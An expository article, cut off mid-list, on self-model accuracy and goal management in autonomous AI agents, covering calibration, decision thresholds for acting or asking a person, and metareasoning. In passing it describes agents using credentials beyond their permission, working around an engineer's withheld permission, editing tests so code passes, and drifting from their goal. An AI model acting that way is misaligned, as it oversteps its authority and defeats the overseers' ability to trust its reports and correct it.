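# Self-Model Accuracy and Safe Goal Management in Autonomous AI Agents

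## What a self-model is and what it means for an agent to manage its own goals

An AI agent is a system that uses tools over many steps to pursue a goal someone has given it. Today it is usually a large language model with other software around it. Agents write programs, search the web and operate other software, and they increasingly work for hours without a person choosing the next step. The agent must then decide what to attempt, how many resources to use and when to give up. The quality of these decisions depends partly on how accurate the agent's information about itself is.

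Suppose a web shop charges some customers twice, and an engineer tells a coding agent to find and fix the fault. The engineer gives it a budget of $20 for tokens, the units of text by which language model providers charge. The agent splits the job into subgoals, which are goals it sets itself as steps towards the one it was given: reproduce the double charge on a test machine, find the responsible code, write a patch, and run the tests. Reproducing the fault looks easy, so the agent allows ten minutes for it. After forty minutes, the fault still hasn't appeared. The agent could keep trying, skip this step and patch the code most likely to be responsible, query the live payments database with a password it happens to have, or stop and ask the engineer.

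### Choosing, funding, revising and dropping subgoals

Goal management means making decisions of this kind. The agent chose to reproduce the fault before reading the code, and it allotted ten minutes to that subgoal. It might now change the subgoal to looking for traces of a double charge in old logs, or drop it. Asking the engineer is a form of deferral, which means stopping, asking or handing the task to a person instead of acting alone.

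Researchers studied such decisions well before language models could make them. Aha (2018), in *Goal Reasoning*, described agents that continually reason about the goals they are pursuing and may change them as a result. In his group's model, the Goal Lifecycle, an agent formulates a goal and selects it after checking that its prerequisites hold and that the agent has the resources. It expands the goal into candidate plans, commits to one and sends it for execution. Then it compares what happens with what it expected. If a surprise affects the goal, the agent can repair the plan, make a new one, defer the goal, reformulate it or drop it.

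In *Hierarchical Task Network planning in the Goal Lifecycle*, Rizzo, Muñoz-Avila and Aha (2026) built a version for simulated vehicles, one of them a boat that rescues tsunami survivors. Every goal has a test for success, a test for whether it has become unachievable, and a deadline. The boat drops a goal that meets either test. When a more urgent goal arises, the old one waits in a stack until the new one is done. If waves have washed people overboard, the boat finds at the base that it has delivered fewer survivors than it believed it was carrying, and it sets a goal of going back to look for the missing people.

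The coding agent's case is harder because nobody can specify in advance when "reproduce the double charge" becomes unachievable. If the agent has tried for forty minutes without success, the fault might be rare, the test machine might be unable to produce it, or the agent might be bad at this kind of work. Telling these apart requires knowing something about the agent as well as the shop.

A general rule of persistence is not enough either, because whether an agent should persist depends on what is blocking it. *Designing a Safe Autonomous Artificial Intelligence Agent based on Human Self-Regulation* (2017) proposes that a blocked agent should look for another route to the same goal, and should be slower to drop goals that are higher in its hierarchy. This is sensible when a software library is missing, but when the engineer has withheld a permission, the same rule leads the agent to look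 for a way around the engineer's decision.

### What a self-model predicts

A self-model is anything in an agent that lets it predict its own success, costs, behaviour or goals. It can be a separate component. For example, *Self-Aware Recursively Self-Improving Agents for Personal Singularity* (2026) describes a stored record with eleven entries, including the agent's goals, competence, uncertainty and authority. The agent consults this record before acting and updates it afterwards only from traceable evidence. But an agent can also hold information about itself in the language model's weights, in its notes, or in its harness (the prompts, tools, control flow and stopping rules around the model).

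Defining a self-model by its predictions is practical because outsiders can check predictions without settling how the agent works internally. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes the evidence on models' self-knowledge as growing from tests of behaviour and sparse from studies of internal workings. Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026) take the same approach to cognitive abilities in general in *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*. They ask what a system can accomplish, leave the mechanism open, and recommend testing the whole system, including its tools. On this view, an agent whose harness looks up its past success rate on similar faults has a self-model, even if the language model alone would guess badly.

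In the web shop case, the four objects of prediction are success (whether this attempt to reproduce the fault will work), resource use (how many minutes and tokens it will take), behaviour (what the agent will do if a test keeps failing) and goals (whether the agent will still be trying to stop the double charges three hours from now). If by then it has slid into doing something else, such as making the tests pass by any means, that is goal drift, a gradual departure of an agent's conduct from the goal it was given.

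An agent can be right about its chance of success, its costs, its behaviour or its goals and still be wrong about another of these. It may correctly expect to fix eight in ten faults but estimate the cost at a third of the true figure. It may predict both success and cost correctly but fail to foresee that it will edit a test when it cannot get its code to pass. Mistakes about some of the four are also easier to catch than mistakes about others. An observer can check predictions of success against a test suite (if the agent has not altered it), predictions of cost against the invoice, and predictions of behaviour against a log of what the agent did. Goals cannot be measured directly, so an observer can only infer them from the agent's conduct in many different situations.

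Published lists of self-knowledge tend to be narrower. Burnell and colleagues include a system's knowledge of its abilities, limitations, memory, learning processes and behavioural tendencies. They do not include cost, which is hard to leave out for an agent that spends other people's money.

### Monitoring and regulation

A prediction matters only if it changes what the agent does. The standard account of that link comes from psychologists who studied how people judge and control their own memory. Nelson and Narens (1990), in *Metamemory*, divided a thinking system into two levels. The object-level performs the task, such as learning a word list, and the meta-level holds a model of the object-level. Drawing on earlier work in control theory, they argued that the meta-level needs this model because a controller must have a model of a process to steer it towards a goal state.

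Two flows of information connect the levels, and Nelson and Narens compared them to the two ends of a telephone handset. Monitoring is like listening, in that the meta-level receives information about how the work is going and updates its model. Regulation, which they called control, is like speaking, in that the meta-level sends instructions to the object-level to start, continue or stop. Regulation returns no information about the object-level, so a system that regulates still needs monitoring. The two are logically independent, so one can work while the other fails.

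Cacioli (2026), in *The Metacognitive Monitoring Battery*, applied this scheme to language models and explained that a system may monitor without regulating. For example, the coding agent writes in its log that the attempts at reproduction are making no progress, and then launches another. Upreti, Sypherd and Belle (2026), in *Agentic Cognitive Depth*, treat this as a distinct failure and propose an architecture with a monitor that watches the whole run and a controller that intervenes when the monitor signals trouble. *LLMs Know When They Know, but Do Not Act on It* (2026) describes a harness with the same structure, in which a learned rule acts on the model's assessments of its own attempts.

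A system may also regulate without monitoring, by applying one policy whatever happens. This can be unsafe even when the policy looks cautious. If an agent asks permission for every step, an engineer who gets forty requests in an afternoon will probably stop reading them and approve the important one along with the rest.

Another agent may have sound regulation but faulty monitoring. It wrongly judges that its patch works, so it installs the patch and closes the ticket while customers keep paying twice. Improving its regulation could make matters worse, because it would act more reliably on its mistaken judgements.

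Nelson and Narens separated judgements made before an act from judgements made after it. An agent uses the first kind to decide how many resources to give a subgoal, and the second to decide whether to report the job as done. Nelson and Narens also insisted that people's reports about their own minds are data, with distortions worth measuring. An agent's statement that it is 80% sure should likewise be treated as data and checked for distortions.

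### Scoring an agent's predictions

In an example with invented numbers, three agents each state their chance of succeeding at each of the same ten repair jobs. To keep the comparison simple, every job turns out the same way for all three.

| Job | Outcome | Agent A | Agent B | Agent C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | success | 60% | 90% | 80% |
| 2 | success | 60% | 90% | 80% |
| 3 | success | 60% | 90% | 80% |
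| 4 | success | 60% | 90% | 80% |
| 5 | failure | 60% | 80% | 80% |
| 6 | success | 60% | 90% | 40% |
| 7 | success | 60% | 90% | 40% |
| 8 | failure | 60% | 80% | 40% |
| 9 | failure | 60% | 80% | 40% |
| 10 | failure | 60% | 80% | 40% |
| Average prediction | 60% succeed | 60% | 86% | 60% |
| Overconfidence | | 0 points | 26 points | 0 points |
| AUROC | | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.71 |
| Brier score | | 0.24 | 0.26 | 0.20 |

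Calibration is how closely stated probabilities match actual frequencies. Agent A says 60% every time and succeeds six times in ten, so it is perfectly calibrated. Agent C is also perfectly calibrated, because four of the five jobs it put at 80% succeeded, as did two of the five it put at 40%. Agent B is badly calibrated, because none of the jobs it put at 80% succeeded.

Overconfidence is the amount by which an agent's average predicted chance of success exceeds its actual success rate. For agent B, it is 86% minus 60%, or 26 percentage points. An agent can be poorly calibrated even when the difference is zero, because overestimates on hard jobs can cancel out underestimates on easy ones.

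Discrimination is the ability to give higher probabilities to the jobs that will succeed than to those that will fail. The usual measure is the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC), which is the chance that the agent rated a randomly chosen success higher than a randomly chosen failure, with a tie counting as half. Six successes and four failures make 24 pairs. Agent A ties on all of them and scores 12/24, or 0.5, which is the score for guessing. Agent B ranks all 24 correctly and scores 1. Agent C rates the success higher in 12 pairs, ties in 10 and rates the failure higher in 2, so it scores 17/24, or 0.71.

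Agent A is the forecaster who is calibrated but cannot discriminate. It can predict its average success rate but not which jobs will fail, so it can't help an engineer choose the four riskiest jobs to take over. Agent B identifies those four perfectly, because they are the ones it rates below 85%, but an engineer who trusts its 80% estimates will approve four jobs that all fail.

The Brier score combines both qualities. It comes from *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability* (Brier, 1950), a US Weather Bureau paper. The score is the average, over all jobs, of the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, where a success counts as 1 and a failure as 0. Lower is better, and 0 is perfect. For agent A, each success adds 0.4² = 0.16 and each failure adds 0.6² = 0.36, so the total is 0.96 + 1.44 = 2.40 and the average is 0.24. Agent B's six successes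 add only 0.01 each, but its four failures add 0.64 each, for an average of 0.262. Agent C's ten terms sum to 2.00, for an average of 0.20.

The Brier score rewards honesty. If the true chance of success is p and the agent states q, the expected score is p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q², which simplifies to (q − p)² + p(1 − p). The agent does best by stating q = p. The second term depends only on the job and is largest when p = 0.5, so comparing Brier scores from different sets of jobs can mislead. The score also doesn't show whether an agent is poorly calibrated or poor at discrimination. Agent B, which ranks jobs perfectly, does worse than agent A, which states the same probability every time. Weather forecasters separate these qualities for the same reason. Wilson's *Verification of probability and ensemble forecasts* lists the Brier score under accuracy and puts reliability (the forecasters' word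 for calibration) and discrimination under separate headings.

Ten jobs are far too few to judge a real agent, because an agent with a true success rate of 80% will succeed on exactly four out of five jobs only about 41% of the time.

### Safety and levels of autonomy

An agent manages its goals safely when the harm it does stays within limits that people have set, and people can still correct it. Neither condition requires self-knowledge. A harness that cuts the coding agent off at $20 limits the bill no matter how wrong the agent's estimate was. An agent with an excellent self-model but the wrong goal would be able to judge accurately how much harm it could do without being stopped. The accuracy of a self-model matters most when the limits leave the agent some discretion and a mistake would do serious harm.

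*Bringing AI to Autonomous Systems* (Sifakis, 2026) draws a distinction between transient and invariant goals that is useful for describing such limits. A transient goal, such as fixing the double charge, ends when the agent reaches it. Invariant goals, such as avoiding collisions and keeping resource use within reason, are ones the agent has to respect at all times. An agent may do damage along the way if it pursues only transient goals, and may never get anything done if it pursues only invariant ones. Some limits are better placed where the agent cannot write to them, as the 2026 design with the eleven-entry self-model does with permissions, audit records and shutdown mechanisms.

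Correction also helps less once the damage is permanent. *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, 2025) distinguishes simulated environments, which people can often reset, from physical ones, where changes persist. The engineer can wipe the test machine, but records deleted from the live payments database may be impossible to recover.

An agent's designers partly decide how much discretion it has. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel adapt the car industry's scale of driving automation into six levels, from an agent that acts only as its principal dictates to one that performs every task without oversight. Because the principal loses control at the top level, they regard it as undesirable unless the agent's reach is contained, its capabilities are limited and it is robustly aligned with what people want. Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for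 AI Agents*, define autonomy by what is left for the user to do, and argue that developers can set it separately from capability. At level 1 the user is an operator, who plans the work and calls on the agent for help. At level 2 the user is a collaborator, who shares the planning and can take over at any time. At level 3 the user is a consultant, whom the agent asks for advice and preferences while it leads the work. At level 4 the user is an approver, whom the agent contacts only when it is stuck or about to do something consequential. At level 5 the user is an observer, who can read the logs and press an emergency off-switch but has no other control.

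Agents rely more on their self-models at higher levels of this scale. When an operator decides when the agent acts, a poor self-estimate mostly wastes time. At levels 3 and 4, the agent itself has to recognise when it needs a person, and Feng and colleagues list how it could do so reliably as an open question. Competence-aware systems, a line of work from robotics, change their own level of autonomy as they learn where they are reliable. At level 5, the agent may correctly judge that a task is beyond its abilities, but the design gives it nobody to ask for help.

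## The decision theory of how accurate a self-estimate must be

How accurately an agent must estimate its chance of success depends on how it uses the estimate. Mostly, it uses the estimate to choose between attempting a task, leaving it alone, and asking a person. Decision theory gives the threshold probability at which the best choice changes, and an error does harm only when it puts the estimate on the wrong side of that threshold.

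### The threshold for attempting a task

Suppose that success is worth G, failure costs L, and declining the task is worth zero. If the agent's chance of success is p, an attempt is worth pG − (1 − p)L on average. This is positive only when p exceeds

p* = L/(G + L).

The threshold depends only on the ratio of loss to gain. It is 0.5 if L = G and 0.99 if L = 99G. *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* (Barkan, Black and Sourbut, 2025) uses the first case, offering language models work contracts that pay $1 for success and fine them $1 for failure.

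The rule is old. Elkan (2001), in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*, gave the general form for machine learning, which is to list the cost of every combination of decision and outcome and take the decision with the lowest expected cost. Horvitz, in *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces*, derived a threshold of this kind for LookOut, a program that read a user's email and guessed whether the user wanted to schedule a meeting. Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues (2018), in *The threshold model revisited*, describe the classic medical version, which is to treat a patient when the probability of disease exceeds 1/(1 + B/H), where B is the benefit of treating someone who is ill and H is the harm of treating someone who isn't. Replacing B with G and H with L gives the same threshold as before, L/(G + L).

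Test designers can also use the formula to calculate the penalty for a chosen threshold. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) proposes telling a model to answer only if it is more than t confident. A correct answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0 and a mistake loses t/(1 − t) points, so a threshold of 0.9 requires a penalty of 9 points.

### The threshold when the agent can ask

Now add a person who is sure to succeed, at a cost of c for their time. Asking is worth G − c, so acting alone is better only when pG − (1 − p)L is more than G − c, which simplifies to

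p > 1 − c/(G + L).

This applies when c is less than G. The new threshold is then always higher than the first, so an agent that can ask an engineer for help should be more reluctant to act alone than an agent with nobody to ask. If asking costs more than the job is worth, declining is better than asking, and the first threshold applies again. Here are some invented figures for the web shop, where an interruption costs $20 of the engineer's time.

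| Action | Gain | Loss | Threshold with nobody to ask | Threshold with the engineer available |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Run a script on the test machine | $10 | $1 | 0.09 | 0.09 |
| Patch the live site, with a quick way to undo it | $100 | $100 | 0.50 | 0.90 |
| Patch the live site, with no way to undo it | $100 | $900 | 0.90 | 0.98 |
| Delete payment records that have no backup | $100 | $9,900 | 0.99 | 0.998 |

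The second formula is a form of Chow's rule from pattern recognition. *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (Chow, 1970) describes the best rule for deciding when a system should reject a pattern instead of classifying it. If the loss is 1 for an error, 0 for a correct label and c for a rejection, the system should label the pattern only when its probability of being right exceeds 1 − c. This is the asking threshold with G + L set to 1. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) points out that the rule requires little precision away from the threshold. When c = 0.2, the threshold is 0.8, so the system should answer whether the probability is 0.88 or 0.96.

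Real helpers make mistakes and take time to reply. If the person succeeds with probability a, the agent should act alone when p exceeds a − c/(G + L). *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (2026) splits the cost of asking into a cost for submitting the question, a cost when the person answers, and a cost for each period the task waits. For a single task, the best policy is to ask after a set number of failed searches. While the agent waits for the answer, it should search again only if the search is likely enough to avoid the answer cost and the rest of the wait. The coding agent that has spent forty minutes failing to reproduce the double charge must decide whether to keep searching or ask, and each failed attempt is evidence that the next will fail too.

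*CATWAY* (Derner, 2026) derives thresholds for robots that can execute an instruction, ask about it or refuse it. It assigns a penalty of 20 to executing an unsafe instruction, 2 to asking about an unsafe one, 1 to asking about a clear one and 0 to executing a clear one. If the instruction is either clear or unsafe, with probability p of being clear, the expected penalty is 20(1 − p) for executing and p + 2(1 − p) for asking. The robot should therefore execute only when p exceeds 18/19, or about 0.95. Increasing the penalty for executing an unsafe instruction to 100 raises this threshold to 98/99 but doesn't change the threshold for refusing, so the robot asks more often but refuses no more often.

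Language models do not reliably apply such rules by themselves. *Language models seek help despite guaranteed score losses in question answering* (You, Jia and colleagues, 2026) let seven fairly small models answer multiple-choice questions or give up points to consult an expert. At the highest deduction, a correct expert answer scored less than a wrong answer of the model's own, yet the models still consulted the expert on between 21% and 94% of trials. *Honesty over Accuracy* (2025) describes frontier models as "effectively penalty-blind" when a prompt states the penalty for errors, although *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (2026) reports training one model to follow whatever target the user sets. It is simpler to put the comparison in the harness, as Derner's gate does. On household instructions, the gate's average loss was 0.28, against 0.57 to 0.83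 for three alternatives, one of which was a prompt containing the full table of losses. Part of that advantage probably comes from the 432 labelled instructions he used to fit the gate, which the prompts did not have.

### What an overestimate costs

The value of an attempt can also be written as (p − p*)(G + L). An agent that overestimates its chances by b will attempt tasks whose true p lies between p* − b and p*, and on each of them it loses (p* − p)(G + L) compared with declining. Suppose G = 1, L = 99 and the true p is 0.90. The threshold is 0.99, so an agent that estimates its chances at 0.995 attempts the task and loses 0.09 × 100 = 9 units on average, because every nine successes gain 9 units in total and the one expected failure loses 99.

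Perez-Lebel, Varoquaux and colleagues (2025) proved a general version of this formula in *Decision from Suboptimal Classifiers*. The expected loss from miscalibration is (G + L) times the distance between the true success rate and the threshold if the miscalibration changes the decision, and zero otherwise. An agent that estimates its chance of success at 0.6 when it is really 0.3 loses nothing at a threshold of 0.99, because it would decline in both cases.

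The same bias does far more harm when the stakes are high. Suppose the true chances of success on an agent's tasks range evenly from 0 to 1, and the agent overestimates all of them by ten points. The bias then lowers the agent's average payoff per task offered by b²(G + L)/2, where b is the bias (0.1), G is the gain from success and L is the loss from failure. At even stakes (G = L = 1), the reduction is 0.01, which is small compared with the 0.25 that an agent with perfect self-knowledge would average. With G = 1 and L = 99, the reduction is 0.5, a hundred times the 0.005 that the perfect agent would average.

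An agent that underestimates itself and wrongly declines a task forgoes at most G, whereas one that overestimates itself and wrongly attempts a task can lose up to L. This is a reason to prefer cautious agents where failures are serious. In the first row of the web shop table, however, the loss is a tenth of the gain, and a timid agent loses more than a rash one.

### Why calibration is not enough

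The three agents from the previous section's scoring example show the value of calibration and of discrimination. A rated all ten jobs at 60%, B rated the six successes at 90% and the four failures at 80%, and C rated five jobs at 80% and five at 40%. The table gives each agent's total if it attempts only the jobs it rates above the threshold and each success earns 1.

| Agent | Total when a failure costs 1 (threshold 0.50) | Total when a failure costs 3 (threshold 0.75) |
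|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 0 |
| B | 2 | −6 |
| C | 3 | 1 |
| B after recalibration | 6 | 6 |

Agent A is perfectly calibrated, but it can only attempt all the jobs or none of them. Its self-estimates add nothing to the base rate, because anyone who knew that six in ten such jobs succeed would make the same choice. Agent C has the same average but earns more because it can tell better jobs from worse ones.

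Agent B does worst with its raw estimates and best after recalibration, which replaces each estimate with the past success rate of jobs given that estimate. If the pattern in these ten jobs held in general, "90%" would become 100% and "80%" would become 0%. Perez-Lebel and colleagues proved that recalibrating and then applying the threshold p* is the best anyone can do with a given set of estimates. Moving the threshold instead works equally well when higher estimates always go with higher success rates. For example, if an agent always overstates its chances by nine points, its owner can subtract nine points from each estimate or raise the threshold from 75% to 84%.

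Recalibration can't fix an estimate that gives the same figure to tasks with different chances of success. Perez-Lebel and colleagues call this grouping loss. It gets worse near the top of the scale, where thresholds for dangerous actions lie. If an agent overstates its chances by nine points, capped at 100%, it will give 100% to every task with a true chance above 91%, and no correction to that figure will show which of those tasks are above 99%.

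Derner found a similar problem in practice. He had models classify each instruction ten times, and the answers were often unanimous, so the vote could not separate reliable answers from doubtful ones. For two of the six model configurations, a gate that relied on the vote alone never executed a clear instruction. On a set of smart-home instructions, that gate's loss was 0.49 per instruction for both. Adding graded scores for ambiguity, infeasibility and risk cut the loss to 0.13 and 0.09.

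In some settings, though, the base rate is most of what an agent needs. You and colleagues also tested eight models on trivia questions, with a larger model as the expert and an external rule choosing between the two answers. The rule gained 0.180 to 0.273 points per question over the model's own choices when it used the model's calibrated confidence in each question, and 0.185 to 0.276 when it used only the model's overall accuracy. The confidence estimates evidently added little useful information beyond the average.

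A correction learned on one kind of work may also fail on another. Derner cites earlier research in which such corrections made calibration worse in about a third of transfers to a new domain. If an agent is overconfident about databases but not about web pages, a single correction will be wrong for both. *Multiple Reject Thresholds* shows that Chow's rule is not optimal when the probabilities contain errors, and proposes a separate threshold for each class.

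### Chains of subgoals

Small errors in a self-estimate grow when a task has many steps. If an agent must complete 20 subgoals and succeeds at each with probability 0.98, its chance of completing them all is 0.98²⁰, or about 0.67. If it estimates its chance at 0.995 for each, it will put its chance of completing the whole task at about 0.90. An error of 1.5 percentage points per step becomes an error of about 24 points overall. If failure does four times as much harm as success does good, the agent should accept the task only when its chance of success is above 0.80, so this agent accepts a task it should decline. To complete all 20 subgoals with probability 0.99, it would need to succeed at each with probability of about 0.9995.

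This calculation assumes that one failure ruins the task and that the agent never catches and fixes a failure. If it fixed half of them, its success rate per step would rise to 0.99 and its chance of completing the task to about 0.82. Good monitoring during the work can therefore partly compensate for unreliability at each step.

The calculation also assumes that failures are independent. If they all have one cause, such as a misreading of how the payment system works, the 20 subgoals succeed or fail together, and the chance of completing the task is 0.98. If at most one subgoal can fail in any attempt, the chance is 0.60. Even an agent that knows its exact success rate per step cannot work out its overall chance without knowing how its failures are related.

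Correlation helps within a chain but hurts when people rely on one agent to catch another's mistakes. If two agents each miss 2% of faults independently, both will miss the same fault once in 2,500 cases. If they have the same blind spots, this happens once in 50. Barkan and colleagues found that every model they tested failed the same 193 of 1,140 programming tasks and passed the same 271. If ten models each failed half the tasks independently, all ten would fail the same task only about once in 1,140. Much of this overlap must come from some tasks being hard, so it is only indirect evidence of shared blind spots. Even so, a second model is little use for checking work that both models fail at.

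### How many trials it takes to verify an estimate

Suppose an agent estimates its chance of success on a type of task at over 99%, and its owner wants evidence. If the true rate were only 99%, the agent would pass n independent trials in a row with probability 0.99ⁿ. To show at 95% confidence that the rate is higher, this probability must be at most 5%, which takes 299 trials in a row without a failure. Quality Digest gives the formula used in manufacturing, n = ln(1 − C)/ln(R), where C is the confidence and R is the success rate. Doctors use a shortcut called the rule of three. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* explains that if nobody in a trial of n patients suffers a certain harm, the upper 95% limit on its probability is about 3/n.

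A single failure raises the requirement to 473 trials. Good agents will also often fail the test, because an agent with a true success rate of 99.5% has only a 22% chance of completing 299 trials without a failure. When G = 1, L = 99 and asking reduces the payoff by 0.1, the threshold is 0.999 and the test requires 2,995 trials without a failure.

These trials count only for tasks of the same kind. An agent that has fixed 299 display faults has not shown that it can fix payment faults, and establishing 99% reliability separately for ten kinds of work would take 2,990 trials. *Bayesian Zero-Failure Reliability Demonstration* (Rahrouh, 2005) studies how many tests a system needs when it must handle several independent types of task. Old trials may no longer count when the agent's model or harness changes. Banks also have few failures to learn from when they backtest their risk models by comparing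 forecasts with later losses.

The count also depends on whether failures are noticed. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* recommends asking how thoroughly investigators looked for harm before treating a count of zero as reassuring. If the shop's test suite cannot detect a double charge, 299 passes show only that the agent can pass those tests.

### Why no single accuracy figure suffices

How accurate an agent's self-estimate must be depends on the stakes, whether the action is reversible, and how burdensome it is to ask first. An agent whose self-estimate is accurate to within five points may be fit to patch a site when it can undo the patch, but unfit to delete records. *Proactive Service Agents* (2026) makes the same point about programs that offer help unprompted, noting that a fixed probability threshold is not guaranteed to be optimal unless the action's other attributes are also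 fixed.

The right measure of accuracy depends on the decision. According to *A Consequentialist Critique of Binary Classification Evaluation Practices* (2025), the Brier score suits separate decisions where the harm from errors is uncertain or varies. AUROC suits rationing, as when an engineer has time to take over only some jobs, and the number varies. When the harm from errors is known and fixed, it is better to measure net benefit at the single decision threshold it implies.

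Designers can often lower the requirement more easily than they can improve the agent. Horvitz recommended limiting the harm from wrong guesses. When LookOut could not identify the day of a meeting, it displayed the whole week and let the user pick. A backup that reduces the loss from 99 times the gain to 4 times lowers the threshold from 0.99 to 0.80, and the owner can check the lower threshold with 14 failure-free trials instead of 299.

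### Whether losses can be priced

This analysis assumes that someone can put a number on L. Derner writes that his cost table states "a preference rather than an estimate". *Why Language Models Hallucinate* calls it impractical to match penalties to real-world harms, because those harms vary by problem, application and user group, so it uses stated thresholds that may be somewhat arbitrary.

Doctors have faced this problem for decades, and *Decision-making in the diagnosis of tuberculous meningitis* reports that there is still no consensus on how to determine the probability at which treatment becomes worthwhile, despite many attempts. Some of the disagreement is about values. Djulbegovic and colleagues multiply the harm of treatment by the weight that the patient gives it relative to the disease, so a patient who minds the side effects twice as much has a threshold twice as high. An agent's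 owner has the further difficulty that other people may bear the loss. For example, the shop gains from a quick repair, but a bad repair harms its customers.

Any confidence threshold implies a ratio of potential loss to potential gain, even if nobody has stated one. An engineer who lets an agent install patches at 95% confidence is assuming that a bad patch does 19 times as much harm as a good one does good. A rough range for this ratio is often enough to decide. If the loss is between 5 and 20 times the gain, the threshold lies between 0.83 and 0.95, and an agent with a well-founded estimate of 0.97 can go ahead if there is nobody to ask.

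The method fails when the range of possible losses is very wide or has no clear upper limit. If the loss could be anywhere from 10 to 1,000 times the gain, the threshold runs from 0.91 to 0.999, and the decision for the same agent depends on a guess about the loss. At 9,999 times the gain, the threshold is 0.9999, and verifying that an agent meets it would take almost 30,000 trials without a failure. Few owners could run that many realistic trials of an action such as deleting payment records. In such cases, owners would do better to withhold the permission or to require a person's approval whatever the agent's estimate.

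## Formal models of agents that ration their own effort and autonomy

The threshold for attempting a task treats the agent's estimate of its chances as fixed. An agent can often improve that estimate by thinking for longer, running another test or asking a person, but each of these takes time or other resources. Rational metareasoning is a theory of how much computation to use on a decision. Competence-aware systems make a similar tradeoff when deciding how much to rely on human help.

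### The value of a further computation

Stuart Russell and Eric Wefald set out the theory of rational metareasoning in *Principles of metareasoning* (1991), treating each step of thinking as an action that uses resources. *Learning to select computations* (2017) defines the value of a computation as the expected improvement in the decision if the agent performs it and then continues optimally, minus a penalty for the resources used. When no computation has a positive value, the agent should stop thinking and act.

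Suppose the coding agent must choose between two patches. Patch 1 is certain to be worth $60 to the shop. Patch 2 is equally likely to be worth $40 or $70, which averages $55, so the agent would choose patch 1. A $2 test would reveal what patch 2 is worth. Half the time the answer would be $70 and the agent would switch, so the test raises the expected worth of its choice from $60 to $65. After subtracting the test's cost, its value is $5 − $2 = $3. If patch 2 could be worth at most $58, the value of the test would be −$2, because no result could change the choice, however unsure the agent was about patch 2's worth.

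The exact value of a computation is generally intractable to calculate (*Improving Human Decision-Making by Discovering Efficient Strategies for Hierarchical Planning*, 2021), so programs approximate it. In *On Optimal Game-Tree Search Using Rational Meta-Reasoning*, Russell and Wefald evaluated each computation as if it were the last. Their Othello program soundly beat a conventional search program that evaluated positions the same way, while examining significantly fewer positions.

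Hay, Russell and colleagues (2014) proved in *Selecting Computations* that whenever the one-step rule recommends thinking further, the optimal policy does too. But the rule tends to stop too early, because it often takes several results to change a decision. If one failed test would not change the agent's choice of patch but two would, the rule gives the first test no value.

Hay and colleagues also proved that the optimal policy's average number of computations is at most the value of perfect information divided by the cost of a computation. In the patch example, that is $5/$2, or 2.5 tests. A single run can be much longer. In one of their examples, an agent compares an option that succeeds half the time with one that succeeds either a third or two thirds of the time. Simulated successes and failures of the second option can keep cancelling out, and if simulations cost little enough, it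 stays worthwhile to run another. Even an ideal agent will therefore sometimes spend more on a decision than the decision is worth, though a hard budget would cut such a run short.

### Performance profiles and persistence

Much of the practical work concerns anytime algorithms, which give better answers the longer they run. *Using Anytime Algorithms in Intelligent Systems* (Zilberstein, 1996) surveys ways to control them. The main tool is the performance profile, which predicts the quality of a result from the time spent on it. An agent's performance profile of its own work is a self-model that can be inaccurate.

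In this example with invented numbers, the coding agent has $20 to spend, in ten units of $2, on two subgoals: reproducing the double charge and finding the customers who need refunds. The table shows how much each successive unit adds to the value of the result. It also shows what an agent that overestimates its progress would expect if it credited each unit spent on reproducing the double charge with $9 too much.

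| Unit spent on the subgoal | Reproducing the fault: true gain | Reproducing the fault: inflated estimate | Finding customers: true gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | $20 | $29 | $14 |
| 2nd | $12 | $21 | $12 |
| 3rd | $6 | $15 | $10 |
| 4th | $1 | $10 | $8 |
| 5th | $0 | $9 | $7 |
| 6th | $0 | $9 | $6 |
| 7th | $0 | $9 | $5 |
| 8th | $0 | $9 | $1 |

Because each further unit adds less to a subgoal than the last, the agent does best by giving each unit to whichever subgoal will gain more from it. An agent with the true figures puts three units into reproducing the fault and seven into finding customers, for a result worth $38 + $62 = $100. It then stops on its own, because another unit would cost $2 and add $1.

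The agent with the inflated estimates spends seven units on reproducing the fault and three on finding customers. It expects a result worth $138 and gets $39 + $36 = $75. It stops only when the budget runs out, because it always expects another $9 for $2.

The kind of error matters more than its size. An agent that doubled its estimate of every gain from reproducing the fault would still split the units three and seven, because doubling a gain of zero leaves it at zero. The harm comes from failing to notice that progress has stopped. Overestimating how much is already done can instead make an agent quit too soon. If it wrongly thinks it has found nearly all the overcharged customers, it will expect little from further searching.

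Monitoring can correct the profile during the work. The technique in *Monitoring the progress of anytime problem-solving* (1996) accounts for the cost of monitoring and how well the monitor can judge the quality of the current solution. In the example, the fifth unit on the fault should bring $9 but brings nothing. If something outside the agent measures the result, the shortfall is a clear warning that the profile is wrong. If the agent measures the result by the same inflated impression, it spends money on checking without correcting the profile.

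### Deciding how long to decide

Working out the value of a computation takes computation, and so does deciding whether that value is worth working out, which leads to an infinite regress. In *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents*, Russell and Subramanian point out that choosing the best computations is often harder than solving the original problem. In *Definition and Complexity of Some Basic Metareasoning Problems*, Conitzer and Sandholm (2003) proved hardness results for three versions of the problem that most real systems would have to solve.

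The usual answer is to end the regress with a rule that takes little computation, such as the one-step rule or Herbert Simon's "satisficing", which means searching until a solution meets a standard set in advance. Russell and Subramanian prefer to optimise the program instead of each decision. They call an agent bounded-optimal if its program does as well as any program could on the same machine in the same environment. Its designers can then do the computationally demanding reasoning beforehand.

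An engineer might find from old logs that the coding agent rarely reproduces a fault after the first twenty minutes, and set a twenty-minute limit in the harness. The limit will be wrong for some faults, and it relies on new faults resembling old ones. But it takes almost no computation to apply and does not depend on the agent's estimate of its own progress.

### How a competence-aware system works

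Basich, Svegliato and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to Optimize Autonomy in Competence-Aware Systems*, count a person's time among the costs of a plan. Their system combines three models:

- The domain model lists the possible situations and actions, what each action costs, and how likely each outcome is. The task is to reach a goal at the lowest expected cost.
- The autonomy model lists the levels of autonomy and the cost of working at each. It includes the autonomy profile, which states the levels the system may use for each action in each situation.
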